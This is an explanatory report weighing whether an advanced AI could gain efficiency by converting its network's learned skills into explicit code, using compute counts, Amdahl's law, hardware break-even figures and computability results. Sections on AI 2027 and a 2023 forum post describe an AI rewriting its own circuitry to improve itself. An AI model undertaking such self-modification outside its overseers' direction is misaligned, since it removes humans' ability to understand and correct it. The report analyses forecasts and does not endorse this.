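# Could an advanced AI become much more efficient by rewriting its learned skills as explicit code?

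## What it means to turn a learned skill into code, and how to measure the gain

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from training rather than from instructions a programmer wrote. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots and coding agents, have learned to add numbers, translate, write software and judge arguments, and they do all of it with the same computationally intensive kind of arithmetic. For some of these skills, an ordinary program can do the same job with a tiny fraction of the computation. Some forecasters therefore expect that a sufficiently advanced AI will work out what its own network has learned, rewrite it as code, and run far faster or with less computation on the hardware it already has. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) makes this a step in its scenario of how superintelligence might arrive. A forum post, *AGI-Automated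 Interpretability is Suicide* (2023), proposed it earlier, for a whole network or for parts of one.

A *learned skill* is something a network can do because training set its weights. *Explicit code* is a program in an ordinary programming language, whose steps a person can read and a processor can run without the network. *Conversion* means replacing a learned skill with explicit code that does the same job. There are two main ways to produce the code. One is mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers study a network's weights and internal activity to find out which computation it performs; *Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers* (2026) does this with small models. The other is program synthesis, the automatic construction of a program from examples, a specification or a scoring function, which can ignore the weights altogether. Symbolic regression is the special case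 of program synthesis that searches for a short formula that fits data or imitates a network. Either method would probably lead to a hybrid system, in which code and networks each do part of the work and a *fallback* sends any case the code does not cover back to the network.

### What a forward pass costs

A network stores numbers, called weights or parameters, in large tables (matrices). Nobody can look through them and find a written rule for, say, carrying the one in addition. To use the network, software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The network multiplies that list by one matrix after another, with some simpler steps in between, and ends with a score for every token that might come next. Each run from input to output is called a *forward pass*, and a language model needs one for each token it writes.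 Most of the computation is matrix multiplication, as the textbook chapter *From Logic to Arithmetic* explains.

This makes the operations easy to count. Multiplying a list of numbers by a matrix takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, so a forward pass takes about two operations per weight for each token. In *Inference Arithmetic*, Finn calculates that a model with 69.35 billion parameters reading 1,024 tokens performs 2 × 1,024 × 69.35 billion operations, or about 142 trillion. Training takes about six operations per weight per token because it must also calculate how each weight should change.

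An estimate of the computation per token needs two corrections. First, many models use a design called mixture of experts, which divides parts of the network into separate blocks and sends each token through only a few of them. As the research group Epoch AI points out, only the weights used for a token, called the *active parameters*, count toward its computation. Second, attention, the mechanism by which the network relates a token to the tokens before it, takes more computation as the text gets longer. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* puts the ratio of this extra work to the rest at roughly T/8D, where T is the number of tokens in the text and D is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. With D at about 8,000, attention adds an eighth to the computation at 8,000 tokens and doubles it at about 64,000.

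This count does not depend on the difficulty of the task. In a standard transformer, the design that nearly all language models share, only the length of the text and of the stored record of earlier tokens varies from one run to the next, as a speaker explained in a talk for AI Engineer; the rest of the model is static. The token that completes "2 + 2 =" therefore takes as much computation as a token in the middle of a hard proof, if the two texts are equally long. Current models can use more computation on a hard question by writing more tokens before they answer, but the question's difficulty still does not change the computation per token.

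### The example of addition

A model with 100 billion active parameters, for example, performs about 200 billion operations per token to add two numbers. A processor adds the same numbers in one instruction.

The gap in energy is even larger. *Mathematical Optimizations for Deep Learning* reports, for an older generation of chips, about 0.1 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for adding two 32-bit whole numbers, and 1.5 picojoules for a 16-bit multiplication and addition such as a network performs. At those rates, the arithmetic of one forward pass takes 0.15 joules, or 1.5 trillion times the energy of the addition. Moving the weights takes still more energy. Reading 32 bits from main memory takes 640 picojoules, so fetching 100 billion 16-bit weights takes 32 joules, though a busy server spreads that over the many users whose tokens it processes together.

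The figure of 200 billion overstates the saving to expect in practice. The single instruction adds two numbers only after they are in the processor and something has determined that they should be added. Suppose a user writes a 20-token message about a rent increase, and the answer takes 4 tokens. Code can supply the answer, but if the network must still read the message to detect that it contains a sum, 20 of the 24 forward passes remain and the saving is a factor of 1.2. If the input is instead a column of figures in a fixed format, code can do the whole job and the network need not run.

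Code can also be placed inside the network. *AI 2027* imagines future models with calculators "baked into their brains". Such a calculator might well give better answers, and the model would no longer have to generate the tokens it now uses to work out sums step by step. But if every other weight still takes part in each pass, a pass takes about as much computation as before. Converting a skill into code saves computation when it removes whole passes, or when engineers can delete the weights that the code has made redundant, which they can do only if those weights serve no other skill.

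Comparing the number of operations can also mislead, because not all operations run equally efficiently on the same hardware. Graphics processors, the chips that run most large networks, are built for matrix multiplication, and code full of branches and look-ups may run inefficiently on them. *AGI-Automated Interpretability is Suicide* calls the assumption that the extracted algorithms would run efficiently on available hardware perhaps the shakiest in its own argument.

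### What conversion is not

People often count other kinds of improvement as conversion, and the evidence for them is much stronger than the evidence for conversion itself.

A chatbot that sends a sum to a calculator is calling a tool that somebody else wrote, so no learned skill has become code. This does show that code and networks can work together, but it also adds a delay, because the model must write the request and wait for the result. *AI 2027* gives this delay as a reason for building the calculator into the model. A less clear case is an agent that writes a script for a job it used to do token by token. That counts as conversion here because new code takes over work that the network was doing, even if nobody examined the weights.

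Running the same network on better low-level code is another separate case, because the skill stays in the weights and the weights stay in use. In *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement*, multiplying two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices took over two minutes with three nested loops in plain Python and about 40 milliseconds with an optimised library, a speedup of more than 3,000 times. *Deep Learning Compilers* (Khatchadourian, 2026) covers software that does this kind of work for whole networks, for instance by fusing neighbouring operations into one. FlashAttention, a widely used method, computes attention in chunks so that the full table of token-to-token scores never has to sit in memory, although the number of operations still grows with the square of the text's length, as *How To Scale Your Model* notes. Developers of large models can't expect a further 3,000-fold speedup from optimised libraries,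 because they began using them long ago.

Distillation trains a smaller network to imitate a larger one. The smaller network can need much less computation, but it is still a network and still performs two operations per active parameter on every token. *AI 2027* also uses "distill" to mean extracting understandable algorithms from a network, which is what this report calls conversion.

Last, a developer may find a training method that yields a stronger network from the same computing power. An AI that did this for its successors would be making a familiar kind of progress. It might set off a *software intelligence explosion*, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI software ever faster without needing more hardware. But the AI would not have to understand or rewrite anything the existing network had learned, so a forecast of rapid software progress is not by itself evidence that conversion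 works.

### Cheaper and more capable

*AI 2027* describes its converted system as both smarter and faster than the one before, but these are separate claims. A system that does exactly what it did before at a tenth of the cost is no more capable on any single task. Its owner can run ten times as many copies for the same money, or let each copy work ten times as long, and this will produce better answers to some problems. The extra computation is of little use when every attempt fails for the same reason, or when the work has to wait for a laboratory experiment.

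Conversion can also raise capability directly. A network that has learned to add may make mistakes on long numbers that a correct program would not. But conversion can lower capability if the code handles only common cases and there is no fallback for the rest. The code also doesn't keep learning, which a commenter on *AGI-Automated Interpretability is Suicide* considers a massive disadvantage wherever further learning would be useful, with arithmetic as an exception because we already know exactly how it works. A fair comparison of the resources used before and after conversion therefore has to hold the quality of the results fixed, and report any change in quality separately.

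### The overall gain

Two numbers determine how much cheaper the whole system becomes. The *saving factor*, s, is how many times cheaper a skill becomes once converted. The *coverage*, f, is the share of the system's total computation that goes to skills which can be converted. Set the original computation at 1. The part that cannot be converted still costs 1 − f, while the converted part shrinks from f to f/s. Hence

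overall gain = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

This is called Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who presented the argument behind it in 1967. The table gives the gain for three values of each number.

| Coverage (f) | s = 10 | s = 1,000 | s = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

With a saving factor of a million, the system becomes about 1.4, 10 or 100 times more efficient if 30, 90 or 99 per cent of its computation can be converted to code. However large s becomes, the gain can never exceed 1/(1 − f). At a coverage of 0.9, raising the saving factor from a thousand to a million increases the gain by only about one per cent, whereas raising coverage from 0.9 to 0.99 increases it about tenfold. A thousandfold gain would require code to take over at least 99.9 per cent of the computation, so the very large ratio in the addition example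 is weak evidence of a large overall gain.

Coverage is a share of computation, not of tasks. Suppose an agent handles 100 requests in a day, of which 90 are routine and take 10 tokens each, and ten are hard and take 10,000 tokens each. Converting all the routine requests to code removes 900 of the 100,900 tokens, so the agent does 90 per cent of its tasks in code but uses less than 1 per cent fewer tokens. Conversely, if one routine job, such as sorting a firm's incoming documents, uses most of the tokens, converting that job alone can give high coverage.

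The formula also overstates the gain because it leaves out the computation needed to manage the converted skill. The system must decide whether to send each case to the code or to the network, and often it must check the result. If this takes 5 per cent of the original computation, a system with a coverage of 0.9 and a very large saving factor reduces its computation by a factor of 6.7 instead of 10. Finding, writing and testing the code also takes resources up front, so there is a net saving only if the skill is used often enough before it has to change.

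Much of the disagreement about conversion is about f. *AGI-Automated Interpretability is Suicide* cites a small transformer that had learned modular addition (addition that wraps round, as on a clock face) and says that three lines of assembly code, the language closest to the processor's own instructions, could do the same work. The commenter accepts that networks are very inefficient at arithmetic, but thinks that only a small subset of cognition resembles it. Planning, for example, depends on estimating which ideas are relevant and which lines of thought are promising, and large networks may already be about as efficient at that as anything can be. Both sides could agree exactly on s for addition and still differ a hundredfold about the gain for the whole system.

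Evidence about conversion can bear on the saving factor s, on coverage f, or on whether an AI could do the converting, but it seldom bears on all three. Comparing a network with a hand-written program on one task measures s for that task, but not how much of a working system's computation goes to similar tasks. Records of what deployed agents use their tokens for would help estimate f. Human researchers took one network apart over several months, which shows that conversion was possible in that case. To do the work itself, an AI would also have to find the skills worth converting, write code that matches them, and recognise where the match fails.

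## Arguments about how much speed a network wastes

Nobody has converted a large network into code, so the case that doing so would greatly reduce computation rests mainly on arguments about how much networks waste. A network could waste computation by running a good algorithm inefficiently, for instance by imitating a computer's memory with matrix multiplications. Training may also have produced a poor algorithm, which would do needless work even if implemented perfectly. The two kinds of waste multiply, so a network that takes ten times as many steps as necessary, and uses a hundred times as much computation as necessary for each step, uses a thousand times as much computation as it needs.

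### Byrnes's imaginary compiler

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes disputes the forecast that developers will find artificial general intelligence (AGI) by automated search, as evolution found the human brain, without understanding how it works. AGI means roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. Byrnes argues that a system found this way would run much more slowly than necessary, probably by many orders of magnitude. His reason applies to trained networks in general.

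Two computers running networks of the same architecture do almost exactly the same operations in the same order, even if one network predicts English words and the other predicts the pixels of an image. For example, both copy 32 bits from one memory to another, then multiply the contents of the same two registers (small storage slots in the processor) and put the result in a third. They differ mainly in the numbers they process. Byrnes allows for small exceptions, such as a step that sets negative values to zero, which may run on one machine but not the other.

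If one computer calculates a fast Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, while the other sorts a list with quicksort, their processors do quite different things. One may use four cores and the other only one, or one may use the graphics processor and the other the central processor.

Byrnes thinks the two networks are no more alike, as algorithms, than the transform and the sorting routine. But the compiler, which translates source code into processor instructions, received the transform and the sorting routine as separate pieces of code and found a suitable plan for each. For both networks it received the same code, written for a generic network, so it produced a single plan that works for any weights.

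To show that the plan matters, Byrnes swaps the two situations. Someone could write both the transform and quicksort as inputs for one universal Turing machine, a theoretical device that can perform any computation by reading and writing symbols on a tape. The two computers would then simulate the same device and execute nearly the same instructions, and both algorithms would run far more slowly than before. The reverse swap needs a "superintelligent compiler" that can understand any algorithm, however obscurely it is written. Byrnes imagines giving it a recurrent network (a design that carries a running summary from one step to the next) with 3 trillion weights. The compiler recognises that the network is approximating random access memory in a very roundabout way, and rewrites the algorithm to use the computer's real memory. The new version runs a billion times faster and makes fewer mistakes.

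The premise about near-identical instructions is correct and favours Byrnes, though less than it may seem to. It shows that nobody fitted the plan to the skill, but the plan may still happen to suit it. Byrnes acknowledges that some learned algorithms do consist of matrix multiplications. His example is the update rule of one type of Hopfield network, an early model of associative memory. That rule is equivalent to a transformer's attention, so a transformer that needed it would run it at full efficiency. The Turing machine is also a somewhat unfair example of uniformity, because its slowness comes from the tape. An ordinary processor is one fixed machine too, and it runs both the transform and quicksort well.

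Byrnes's own view of what training is good for limits the coverage, f, that his argument can support. He writes that automated design is best for algorithms that take little computation to run and are too complicated for people to write. Image recognition fits this description because it has to capture details like the shape and colouring of trucks. But his examples of waste are memory and sorting, operations that programmers have known how to write for decades. His argument therefore supports a very large saving factor for general-purpose operations that a network imitates, but gives no reason to think that such operations take up most of a network's computation. He also did not expect the compiler to exist before AGI does.

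### An architecture that suits the chip

A commenter on Byrnes's post doubted that the slowdown was "necessarily very large". Developers can start from the most efficient hardware they know how to build and pick an architecture whose operations run well on it. The network then only has to learn how to do the job with those operations. The commenter thought this might still waste some speed, but not a lot.

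The commenter also proposed making the disagreement exact by finding the best fixed, homogeneous circuit layout that can do both the Fourier transform and quicksort, then measuring its overhead against a circuit for just one of them. With two algorithms, the overhead can't exceed a factor of two, because a designer could put both specialised circuits side by side and leave one idle. The comparison would then have to include a third algorithm, and so on. The commenter expected that some layout could run basically any algorithm that anyone cares about with an overhead far below a factor of ten.

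The side-by-side construction doesn't establish that figure. It gives a factor of three for three algorithms and a thousand for a thousand, so an overhead below ten depends on how much circuitry different algorithms can share. For the Fourier transform there is some evidence in the commenter's favour. Each number in the output depends on every number in the input, so data must travel across the whole chip, which looks awkward for a uniform grid. Yet a specialised chip has the same difficulty. *A Complexity Theory for VLSI*, a thesis from 1980, proves that a chip of area A that transforms N points in time T must satisfy

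A × T² ≥ c × N² × log² N

for some constant c, and gives designs that come close to this limit. More recently van Putten, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Slide FFT on a homogeneous mesh in wafer-scale computing*, worked out how to run the transform on a very large chip from the company Cerebras, which consists of a uniform mesh of processing elements. Their method slides data between neighbouring elements in step to keep the memory overhead down. But these elements run programs. They show that homogeneous hardware can suit a Fourier transform, and say little about whether a homogeneous network could learn to do one cheaply.

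The reply also doesn't account for the size of the task. An overhead of ten assumes that both circuits being compared are about the right size for the algorithm. If a forward pass uses 200 billion operations only to add two small numbers, the overhead is far more than ten whatever the network's architecture. The commenter's premise therefore supports a small saving for skills that use most of a network, but Byrnes's argument still holds for small skills inside a large one. Most passes presumably fall somewhere in between and do several things at once, and researchers have no agreed way to divide a pass's computation among them.

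Byrnes answered with two examples. In the first, no human has ever thought of tree search, the method by which game programs look ahead through possible moves, so a network has to invent it during training. Tree search has to query a model of the game repeatedly, keep track of its place, play through part of an imaginary game, and then go back and update the model. Byrnes doubted that a plain LSTM, a common type of recurrent network before transformers, performs the right kind of operations. In the extreme case, it could emulate a Turing machine that does tree search, but he expected this to be orders of magnitude slower. His second example was replay learning, in which a system stores records of past games in a database and later learns from them again. An LSTM can imitate a database in principle, but it is poorly suited to doing so.

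Byrnes agreed that someone could measure how badly an LSTM would struggle with these tasks, which neither he nor the commenter had done. He also raised the objection that developers gave up plain LSTMs years ago and will keep moving to better designs. He welcomed this, since his main claim was that people would design the important parts of an AGI. But better designs weaken the case for converting a finished system into code. If engineers supply a real memory and a real search procedure from the start, the network never has to imitate them, and a later compiler has less waste to remove. Current agents already keep notes in files and run programs, so some of the waste in Byrnes's examples has probably gone.

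### How Agent-4 becomes Agent-5

*AI 2027*, which appeared in April 2025, puts the rewriting into a story. A fictional company, OpenBrain, runs 300,000 copies of an AI called Agent-4, each of them better at AI research than any human. The company has asked Agent-4 to design its successor. Working out a network's mechanisms from the bottom up was too hard for the previous model, Agent-3, but in November 2027 Agent-4 finally understands its own circuits and untangles them. Its successor, Agent-5, is "somewhere between a neural net and a traditional computer program", with much of the old weights rewritten as code that is readable but very long and arcane. (The authors added a note in November 2025 that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.)

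They suggest that the work might go in four steps:

1. Agent-4 runs huge numbers of small experiments on tiny networks and builds theories of how they learn and store information.
2. It uses these theories to find understandable and more efficient algorithms for tasks such as image recognition, or predicting text as well as GPT-2, a language model from 2019.
3. It finds out which of its techniques still work on larger networks, and improves them until some scale efficiently.
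4. It applies those techniques to itself and identifies the important circuitry.

The second step goes furthest beyond what people have done. It is presented as an extension of existing work on how small networks add numbers, but unlike predicting ordinary text with understandable code, addition was a solved problem before anyone trained a network to do it. The step would also be a good early test of the idea. The largest version of GPT-2 has about 1.5 billion parameters and so needs roughly 3 billion operations per token. A program that matched its predictions with a few million operations per token would be strong evidence that conversion can work well beyond arithmetic, and someone could produce it long before anything like Agent-4 exists.

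One argument for why understanding a network could improve it so much is that gradient descent, the method that trains networks, is a local search. It makes small changes that each help a little, and it can get stuck in a design that only a large change would improve. In this argument, gradient descent resembles evolution, which left humans with a flawed eye and with a brain whose size depends on the width of the birth canal. An AI that understood the network's design could make the large change deliberately.

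This supports the claim that better algorithms exist than the ones training finds, but it gives little support for writing them as code. A surgeon who could redesign the eye would presumably still build it from living tissue, and an AI that found a better algorithm might well implement it as a better network. The premise is therefore at least as good a reason to expect rapid improvement in AI software generally as to expect conversion to code.

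Their other reason is that language models often learn complicated rules of thumb for a narrow domain where a general method exists. Their example is arithmetic, and they think it is probably not the only one, because more complicated mental operations probably also have more and less general forms. This is a good argument that explicit code would be more accurate, but a weaker argument that it would be faster, since rules of thumb often take less computation than the general method. A strong chess player who sees at a glance that a position is lost does far less work than a program that proves it by searching every continuation. Using the search instead would make the judgement more reliable but much slower.

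*AI 2027* gives no figure for how much the conversion to code would save, so it is not a forecast of a thousandfold fall in running costs. In the scenario, OpenBrain goes from 300,000 copies of Agent-4 to 400,000 copies of Agent-5, a modest increase. The large jump is in how good each copy is at research.

AI 2027 gives a practical reason for Agent-4 to work on interpretability. The field needs a lot of thinking and relatively few large experiments, so it benefits most from cheap and plentiful AI researchers while computing power is scarce. This seems right, but it bears on whether an AI would attempt conversion, not on how much conversion would save. An AI can put a great deal of effort into a problem whose best solution saves little.

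### How much of thinking resembles arithmetic

The 2023 post *AGI-Automated Interpretability is Suicide* makes a similar prediction with a shorter argument. An AI smart enough to solve interpretability would write down the algorithms its own mind uses, replace parts of its network with them, and from then on improve itself by editing code, without expensive training runs. Besides the shaky assumption about hardware, the author lists others, including that networks can be turned into algorithms at all and that algorithms are easier to reason about than weights. The author allows that something like an "aesthetic box" could remain a network while the AI rewrites the rest.

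In the discussion below the post, the author defends the assumption that networks can become algorithms partly by pointing out that a network is already a mathematical function. One could write the function out, or approximate it with a polynomial and discard the terms that contribute least. Writing it out saves no computation, because the written function contains the same multiplications as the network. The polynomial is worse because it has so many terms. A language model may represent each token as a list of about 8,000 numbers, and a polynomial in 8,000 variables that includes every term up to the third degree has about 85 billion coefficients for each number it outputs. An AI would have to know in advance which few terms matter, and that requires the understanding that the polynomial was supposed to provide.

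The author's better argument is that training, like evolution, needs a smooth path from a version that doesn't work to one that does. Evolution never made bones out of steel, although steel bones would be stronger, because no series of small, useful changes leads to them. Likewise, there may be algorithms that an intelligent designer could find but no training run can reach. *AI 2027* made the same local search argument two years later. In both cases, the argument shows how training could miss better algorithms, but not that any exist for a given skill.

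The commenter who thinks that little of cognition resembles arithmetic had worked with neural networks for a couple of decades. This commenter placed arithmetic at one end of a spectrum and, at the other, perception and planning in varied surroundings, as well as writing poems, which all depend on a very large number of associations between meanings. The commenter cited Moravec's paradox, the observation that chess and arithmetic are hard for people and easy for computer programs, while the reverse is true of seeing and walking. On this view, a network needs a lot of computation for tasks at the far end of the spectrum because the tasks are hard, and rewritten code would need about as much.

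Planning illustrates the disagreement between the author and the commenter. The commenter thinks people plan by something like Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a sample of possible continuations and favours the promising ones. The search procedure is simple to write as code, and the author says whatever version a giant network has learned is probably very bad by comparison. The commenter accepts that code could simplify the procedure, but expects no such gain for the estimates that guide the search.

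The gain then depends on how the computation divides between the procedure and the estimates. Suppose a language model plans by writing out its search, with 20 tokens that only keep track of the tree for every token of judgement. Moving the tracking into code removes 20 of every 21 passes through the network, so planning takes about 1/21 of the computation. If the model instead writes 20 tokens of judgement for every token of tracking, the same change saves only about 5%. The commenter's premise favours a small gain in the second case, but a large gain is still possible in the first. Neither side offered measurements.

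The commenter objected that code stops learning, and the author answered that the proposal concerns the algorithm a network has already learned and doesn't change how the network learns. This is a fair answer if the AI keeps the original network, trains it further, and converts it again when it has improved. But the AI must then spend compute on the conversion again each time. In *AI 2027*, the weights of Agent-2 change every day. If later models work the same way, conversion makes sense mostly for skills that have stopped changing. Continued learning therefore reduces how much of a system is worth converting if the system has to keep up with new information, and matters much less if it does the same work every day.

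### The break-even point on an accelerator

The 2023 author's worry about hardware is the easiest part of the dispute to check. AI accelerators do a lot of arithmetic for every number they move. Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano*, a grant-maker's notes of conversations with an alignment researcher, records his observation that traditional central processors did less computation per unit of communication than graphics processors do. Explicit code usually does little arithmetic on each number it fetches, so whether it runs faster than the network depends on how many fewer operations it uses.

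Let a network need N operations for a job and a program C instructions. If the chip performs R network operations per second and r program instructions per second, the program takes less time whenever

N / C > R / r

The break-even point is R / r. Nvidia rates its B200, a widely used data-centre accelerator, at about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second in the units that multiply matrices. Its general-purpose units reach about 75 trillion 32-bit operations per second, counting a combined multiplication and addition as two operations. An ordinary instruction such as a comparison counts as one, so r is at most about 37.5 trillion and the break-even point is at least 60.

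Branches slow code on the B200 chip, which runs threads (separate strands of a program) in groups of 32 that share one instruction at a time. When all 32 threads need different instructions, they run one after another, and the chip's rate falls to about 1.2 trillion instructions per second. Look-ups can slow the code further. The B200 reads about 8 trillion bytes per second from its main memory, and each read from a random location fetches at least 32 bytes, so it can do about 250 billion look-ups per second. The code could also run on a central processor. One with 128 cores at 2.7 gigahertz, each finishing two instructions per cycle, runs about 0.7 trillion instructions per second.

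The network's own speed also varies. A B200 approaches 2,250 trillion operations per second only when it processes several hundred tokens together, so that each weight it fetches serves many users. With a single user, it must read two bytes of weights for every two operations, which limits it to about 8 trillion operations per second. The table gives the break-even point for both cases.

| How the code runs | Instructions or look-ups per second | Break-even, busy server | Break-even, single user |
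|---|---|---|---|
| B200, all threads in step | 37.5 trillion | 60 | 0.2 |
| B200, every thread on its own branch | 1.2 trillion | 1,900 | 7 |
| 128-core central processor | 0.7 trillion | 3,200 | 11 |
| B200, one random look-up per step | 0.25 trillion | 9,000 | 32 |

These figures are rough. Networks seldom reach more than about half the rated speed, which would halve the figures for a busy server. But a network that works with 4-bit numbers runs up to four times as fast on the same chip, which could quadruple the figures. A central processor also draws about half the power of a B200, so the break-even point in its row is closer to 1,600 when measured by energy.

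The choice of hardware doesn't change the conclusion for arithmetic. The network uses 200 billion operations where the program uses a few instructions, so even with a break-even point of 9,000, the program is millions of times faster. Byrnes's figure of a billion is also surprisingly close. His network of 3 trillion weights performs about 6 trillion operations per step. If all of them together achieve one memory look-up, and a look-up on the B200 takes as long as 9,000 network operations, the real look-up is about 670 million times faster. The weak part of his example is the assumption that a network of that size does nothing else.

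Conversion looks much less promising if the commenter on Byrnes's post was right that the overhead is below ten. If that overhead is a ratio of operations, code could reduce the number of operations by less than a factor of ten. On a busy server, it would need to reduce them by a factor of at least 60 just to match the network's speed, so converting the skill would make it slower. Conversion might still help on a machine with a single user, but large AI companies process many users' tokens together to avoid running their chips that way.

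Judging an argument or choosing a word probably lies between these extremes. A program that replaced a whole forward pass of a model with 100 billion active parameters on a busy server would break even at about 22 million random look-ups per token, or one for every 4,500 active weights. To be ten times faster than the network, it could make only 2.2 million. If choosing the next word of a legal opinion draws on a few thousand relevant facts and rules, and the program can find them quickly, code could be much faster. If it depends on small contributions from hundreds of millions of associations, as the commenter on the 2023 post believes, the network is already faster on this chip.

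Newer chips have raised the break-even point for code. For Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, the same calculation gives about 30 for threads that run in step, half the figure for the B200. The matrix units gained more speed than the general-purpose ones, so a program that would have run twice as fast as the network on the H100 only matches its speed on the B200.

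## What computation theory says about finding a faster equivalent program

Byrnes's imaginary compiler takes any algorithm, however obscure, and returns a fast program that does the same thing. Computer scientists studied versions of this task long before large language models existed. Their results show that a search for such a program can succeed in principle. They also show how much computation it takes to search without guidance and to check the result, and how much memory it takes to store what the network has learned.

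### Hutter's search through proofs

An early general method, Levin search, runs all possible programs side by side and checks each output. A program *l* bits long gets 2^−l of the computing time, so the search can take 2^l times as long as the program it finds. For a program of only 100 bits, that is a factor of about 10^30. The method also needs a problem whose answers can be checked quickly, such as factoring a number.

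Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, replaced this huge factor with a factor of five. His program, M, receives an algorithm p* and an input x, and returns what p* would return. As *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) explains, M searches through proofs instead of programs. It runs three routines at the same time:

1. With 10 per cent of the computing time, M writes out every possible proof in a formal system, one after another. Whenever a proof shows that some program p gives the same output as p* on every input, and that p never takes longer than a limit t, M adds p and t to a list.
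2. With another 10 per cent, M calculates the time limits on the list for the actual input x, and notes which program has the lowest.
3. With the remaining 80 per cent, M runs the program with the lowest limit so far. It allows 1 step, then starts again with 2, then 4, 8 and so on, and switches to a better program between rounds if it has found one. When a program finishes, M prints the answer and stops.

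For any program p that has such a proof, the running time satisfies

time of M ≤ 5 × t(x) + d × (time to calculate t(x)) + c

The restarts can use up to 4 × t(x) steps. The third routine gets only 80 per cent of the time, so this bound rises to 5 × t(x). The numbers d and c depend on p but not on the input. Hutter's example is the multiplication of two n by n matrices. Given only the schoolbook method, which takes about 2n³ steps, M would, for large enough n, come within a factor of five of the running time of Strassen's method, which is a constant multiple of n^2.81.

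M is useless in practice because c is roughly 40 × 2^(L+1) × L², where L is the length of the proof in bits. For a proof of 200 bits, or 25 characters, c is about 5 × 10^66 steps. A computer that does 10^18 steps per second would need about 10^41 years. A proof about a network would be much longer, since its last line contains p*, including all the weights. With 100 billion 16-bit weights, L is at least 1.6 trillion, and c has about 480 billion digits. A better search could copy the weights into the statement instead of guessing them, but it would still have to guess the argument about them bit by bit.

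Hutter points out that M can save its place in the list of proofs, so it spends time c on the search only once, however often it runs. But nobody could ever run enough forward passes for the time saved to make up for c.

The theorem also doesn't imply that a faster program exists. If the network is already the fastest program for the job, M runs it up to five times more slowly. Manuel Blum proved in the 1960s that some problems have no fastest program, only an endless series of faster and longer ones. M avoids this difficulty because it considers only programs that come with a proof.

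Hutter hoped that a good theorem prover could replace the blind enumeration and make c smaller. An AI that guessed a promising program and then proved it equivalent to the original would replace the enumeration in this way, and c would become the time the AI needs. The theorem gives no estimate of that time, and no sensible AI would search the way M does, so the theorem is poor evidence for or against an AI succeeding at conversion.

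### Checking that two programs behave alike

No general equivalence checker can replace the proofs by testing each candidate program. In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Some programs give the same outputs as this adder and others don't, so no procedure can decide for every program whether it matches the adder.

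To see why, suppose someone had built the checker. Take any program Q, and write a new program that first runs Q, ignores the result, and then adds two numbers. The new program matches an ordinary adder only if Q eventually stops. The checker could therefore find out whether any program stops, and Alan Turing had already shown in 1936 that no procedure can do that. (If one could, a programmer could write a program that asks the procedure about itself and then does the opposite.)

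Rice's theorem rules out a single method that can check whether any two programs are equivalent, but people and AIs can still prove that two particular programs are. The theorem also does not apply to a fixed network that accepts inputs up to a fixed length. Such a network always stops after a number of operations that its developers can count in advance, and it has only finitely many possible inputs, so a checker could in principle try them all.

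The time needed to try every input depends on how many there are. At one forward pass per input and 200 billion operations per pass, a B200 running at its rated speed would try all million pairs of three-digit numbers in about 90 seconds. For pairs of 32-bit numbers, it would need about 52 million years. A 20-token message, with 100,000 possible tokens in each place, has 10^100 versions, too many for any computer to try.

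Logical methods can check many inputs at once. *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* (Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2022) translates the question of whether two networks are equivalent into constraints for an SMT solver, software that decides whether any values satisfy a set of constraints. The networks count as equivalent if the solver proves that no input makes their outputs differ by more than an agreed amount. Eleftheriadis and colleagues found that network size severely limits the method. In a common type of network, each unit passes on positive values and sets negative ones to zero, so 1,000 units have up to 2^1,000 combinations of states. A solver can exclude many of these together, but a large language model has millions of units and uses them again for every token.

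The difficulty also depends on how closely the code must match the network. Matching every score to the last bit means reproducing the network's rounding errors, but code that only has to choose the same next token nearly always can be much simpler, and random testing is enough to check it. Suppose the code and the network agree on 3 million inputs drawn at random from real use. Then, with 95 per cent confidence, they disagree on fewer than one input in a million. The 3 million forward passes take a B200 less than five minutes at its rated speed. This result holds only while new inputs resemble the tested ones, and one error in a million may still be too many if that error would do serious harm. For most skills, though, the difficulty of proving equivalence is not a serious obstacle to conversion.

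### Skills with no separate specification

Stating what the program should do is a harder problem. For addition, arithmetic defines the correct output, so a programmer can prove an adder correct without looking at any network. The programmer would not want the adder to be equivalent to a network, because it would then repeat the network's mistakes on long numbers.

Nobody has a comparable definition of a convincing argument or a tactful reply. Hutter acknowledges this limit: "For poorly specified problems, Theorem 1 does not help at all." One can make such a problem well specified by using the network itself as p*, but M would then accept only programs that match the network on every input, including the accidents of its training. It would reject a simple rule that matches the network on 99.9 per cent of inputs and does better on the rest. The fastest exact equivalent might be hardly faster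 than the network, even if a much faster program could do the job just as well.

Whoever converts such a skill must therefore decide which parts of the network's behaviour belong to the skill and which are errors. People can grade a sample of disagreements between the code and the network, but this is slow, and graders often disagree about tact. An AI could grade them faster, but if the judge is the same network that is being converted, the code will reproduce its faults. A skill with an independent test, such as whether a program passes its software tests or an account balances, avoids this difficulty. This is a reason to expect coverage, f, to be higher for systems that mostly do bookkeeping or data processing than for those that mostly give advice.

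### How much space the facts take

Suppose a program must give the birthplaces of a million people, each of whom could come from any of 1,024 towns. There are 1,024^1,000,000 possible sets of answers, but only 2^B different programs that are B bits long. For every set to have its own program, B must be at least 10 million, or ten bits per person. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) uses the same counting argument for the weights of a network, and the argument also holds for code in any programming language.

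Code saves space only when the facts follow a pattern. A program can calculate the weekday of any date, so it doesn't need to store a list of dates and weekdays. But Li (2026) points out in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* that someone who knows only that an institution was founded between 1500 and 2025 still needs about nine more bits of information to give the exact year, and reasoning can't supply them.

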